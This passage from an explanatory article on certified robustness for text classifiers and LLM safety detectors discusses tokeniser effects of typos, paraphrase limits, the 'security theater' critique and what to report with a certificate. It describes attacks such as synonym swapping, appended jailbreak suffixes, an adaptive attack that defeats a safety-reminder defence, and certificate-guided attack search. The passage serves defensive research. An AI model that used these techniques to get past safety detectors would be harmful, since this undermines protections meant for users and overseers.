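A better distance measure could reduce the conflict, and synonym lists are one attempt to provide one. A perfect measure would place every input closer to all inputs with the same correct label than to any input with a different label, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. With such a measure and one labelled example of each class, anyone could classify a new input correctly by choosing the nearest example.

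### Typing errors and paraphrases

People also tend to consider a change small if it is hard to notice, whereas a certificate counts changes in a particular unit. In *Noisy Text Data*, Kumar, Makhija and Gupta (2020) use a film review that includes the words "that loves its characters and communicates something rather beautiful about human nature". They replaced some characters with ones from neighbouring keys, so that "its" became "8ts", "and" became "abd", "rather" became "rathee" and "nature" became "natuee".

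BERT's tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, represents "nature" as a single token. It has no token for "natuee", so it splits the word into "nat", "ue" and "e". The table gives the edit distance between the original and the mistyped sentence in each of three units.

| Unit | "natuee" only | All four errors |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | 1 | 4 |
| Words | 1 | 4 |
| BERT's tokens | 3 | 8 |

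A certificate for two edited tokens doesn't cover even one mistyped letter in "nature". Certificates for replaced tokens don't cover errors that add a token. If "8ts" is the only error, 11 of the first 13 positions have a different token from the original.

Newer tokenisers also split mistyped words. For example, "young" is one token, but "youneg" becomes "you" and "neg" (*Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, 2025). *TokSuite* (2025) compares language models with different tokenisers and finds that models whose tokenisers keep whole words as tokens tend to be more vulnerable to such noise. Even a stray space between a prompt and a suffix can change how the text divides into tokens. When Chen and colleagues stopped checking that their attack optimised exactly the tokens the model would receive, the attack's success rate fell from 88.0% to 9.3%.

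The certifier can avoid this mismatch by counting edits in the same units that the attacker can change. In *CERT-ED*, Huang and colleagues count words separated by spaces, whatever tokeniser the model uses. Four mistyped words are then four edits, however many tokens they produce. Word-level certificates also cover small spelling changes, because r changed letters can affect at most r words. Spaces are an exception, since changing "human nature" to "humannature" takes one character edit but two word edits.

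Cullen and colleagues describe the same difficulty for continuous changes. A certificate for the straight-line distance covers much less when an attacker can change every value a little. A CIFAR-10 colour image consists of 3,072 numbers. If each number runs from 0 to 1, a straight-line radius of 1 covers changing all of them at once only by up to 1/√3,072 each, or about 0.018, which is less than five of the 255 brightness steps.

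A certificate based on counting changed words cannot cover paraphrases. The film review could be reworded as "which is fond of everyone in it, with lovely insights into mankind", which has 12 words, like the original, but shares none with it. A certificate that covered this version would need a radius of 12, which would also include every other 12-word text, even a harsh criticism of the film. Only a classifier that gave all these texts the same answer could have such a certificate. A better proof cannot remove this limit, and Huang and colleagues therefore treat attacks that paraphrase whole sentences separately from those that make a few local edits.

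### Which system has the guarantee?

The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, not to the base classifier run alone on the full text. A company may be tempted to run the base classifier alone because it needs one model call per answer, while the smoothed classifier may need 1,000. In Huang and colleagues' tests on film reviews, Jin and colleagues' synonym-swapping program reduced the accuracy of an ordinary RoBERTa classifier from 94.8% to 8.0%, and that of the version smoothed by deletion from 87.9% to 54.0%.

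Certifying one component, such as a safety detector in front of a chat model, doesn't certify the system around it. The certificate also doesn't cover attackers who plant a backdoor during training or steal the model.

Beyond the certified radius, the smoothed classifier may be robust or fragile. Cullen and colleagues suggest that a missing certificate may be the only reliable information users can act on. However, a missing certificate is a reason for caution, but not a sign of an attack, since the vote may have been close, the certifier may have drawn too few copies, or the masking rate may have been too low for any text to be certified.

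### Security theatre or partial protection?

Cullen and colleagues argue that current certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security", where security theater means visible measures that reassure people without protecting them. They object more to how certificates are presented than to the proofs. Terms such as "certified defense" and "guarantee" suggest general protection, and an organisation that believes it has such protection may see no need for other security measures.

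Cullen and colleagues also argue that certificates can help attackers. Their attack in *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) uses certificates to decide where to search. It produced minimal adversarial changes 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median size of the change by more than 10%. They therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. This is a sensible precaution, but an attacker with full access to the model could calculate the certificates anyway. The attack doesn't weaken the guarantee, because it saves time by skipping the certified region.

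Cullen and colleagues consider two objections to their position. The first is that any improvement makes a model more secure, even if the protection is incomplete. They accept this, but expect complacency to outweigh the benefit. The second is that certificates are a research tool for specialists, who know the tool's limits, and that suitable explanations for other users can come later. They answer that decisions about AI systems also involve people without technical knowledge, who may overestimate what a certificate means. Both answers depend on how people interpret certificates and whether they then neglect other measures, and Cullen and colleagues present no study of either.

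Chen and colleagues defend certification by arguing that only a proof covers attacks nobody has invented yet. One defence they tested adds a safety reminder to the prompt. With it, Llama-3-8B refused at least 90% of harmful requests under each of six attacks whose designers had no access to the defence, but it refused none under an attack with full access. A valid certificate rules out this kind of failure for changes within its radius.

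The guarantee's value depends on how large a change real attackers need to make. In a spam detection example from Huang and colleagues, the attack program Clare fooled an unprotected model by inserting two words into a message. CERT-ED classified the altered message as spam with a certified radius of three edits, so even this small radius was enough to guarantee that the two insertions had not changed its answer. Attack programs for chat models commonly append 20 tokens. The best detector of Chen and colleagues has an average radius of about two tokens anywhere in the prompt, so presenting it as protection against such attacks would be security theatre.

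Chen and colleagues themselves recommend using certificates alongside attack tests, monitoring, access controls and human oversight.

### What to report with a certificate

Stating the guarantee's conditions alongside the radius can prevent most misreadings. The table gives both for Huang and colleagues' results for deletion on film reviews.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| The certified classifier | RoBERTa, smoothed by deleting each word with probability 0.9 |
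| The rule for its answer | The class with the most votes |
| The changes covered | Inserted, deleted or replaced words, in any combination |
| The unit | Words separated by spaces |
| The test data | 25,000 labelled film reviews |
| The typical radius | Median of two edits |
| The largest possible radius | Six edits at this deletion rate |
| Confidence | 95% for each review |
| Model calls | 1,000 copies to choose the class and 4,000 to certify it |
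| Accuracy on unaltered text | 88.26%, compared with 93.47% without smoothing |

For a safety detector, the report should also give the decision threshold and the false alarm rate on a fresh set of harmless prompts. If the noise leaves part of the input intact, the report should identify that part and explain why an attacker can't change it.

Cullen and colleagues add that a radius means little without some knowledge of the data. A radius of 2 may include many ordinary inputs or none. The report should therefore give the distance to the nearest real examples of other classes and, for text, an estimate of the fewest edits that change the correct label. People would have to judge whether edits change the label, as they did for the altered digits.

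Users also need to know how often a certified answer is wrong. Researchers can calculate this from the labelled test data they already have, by counting certificates on misclassified inputs as well as on correctly classified ones.

Computing requirements are harder to compare. Cullen and colleagues ask for figures on running time, memory and how much of the work can run in parallel. An annual competition compares interval-bound methods under common conditions, but it doesn't include randomised smoothing.
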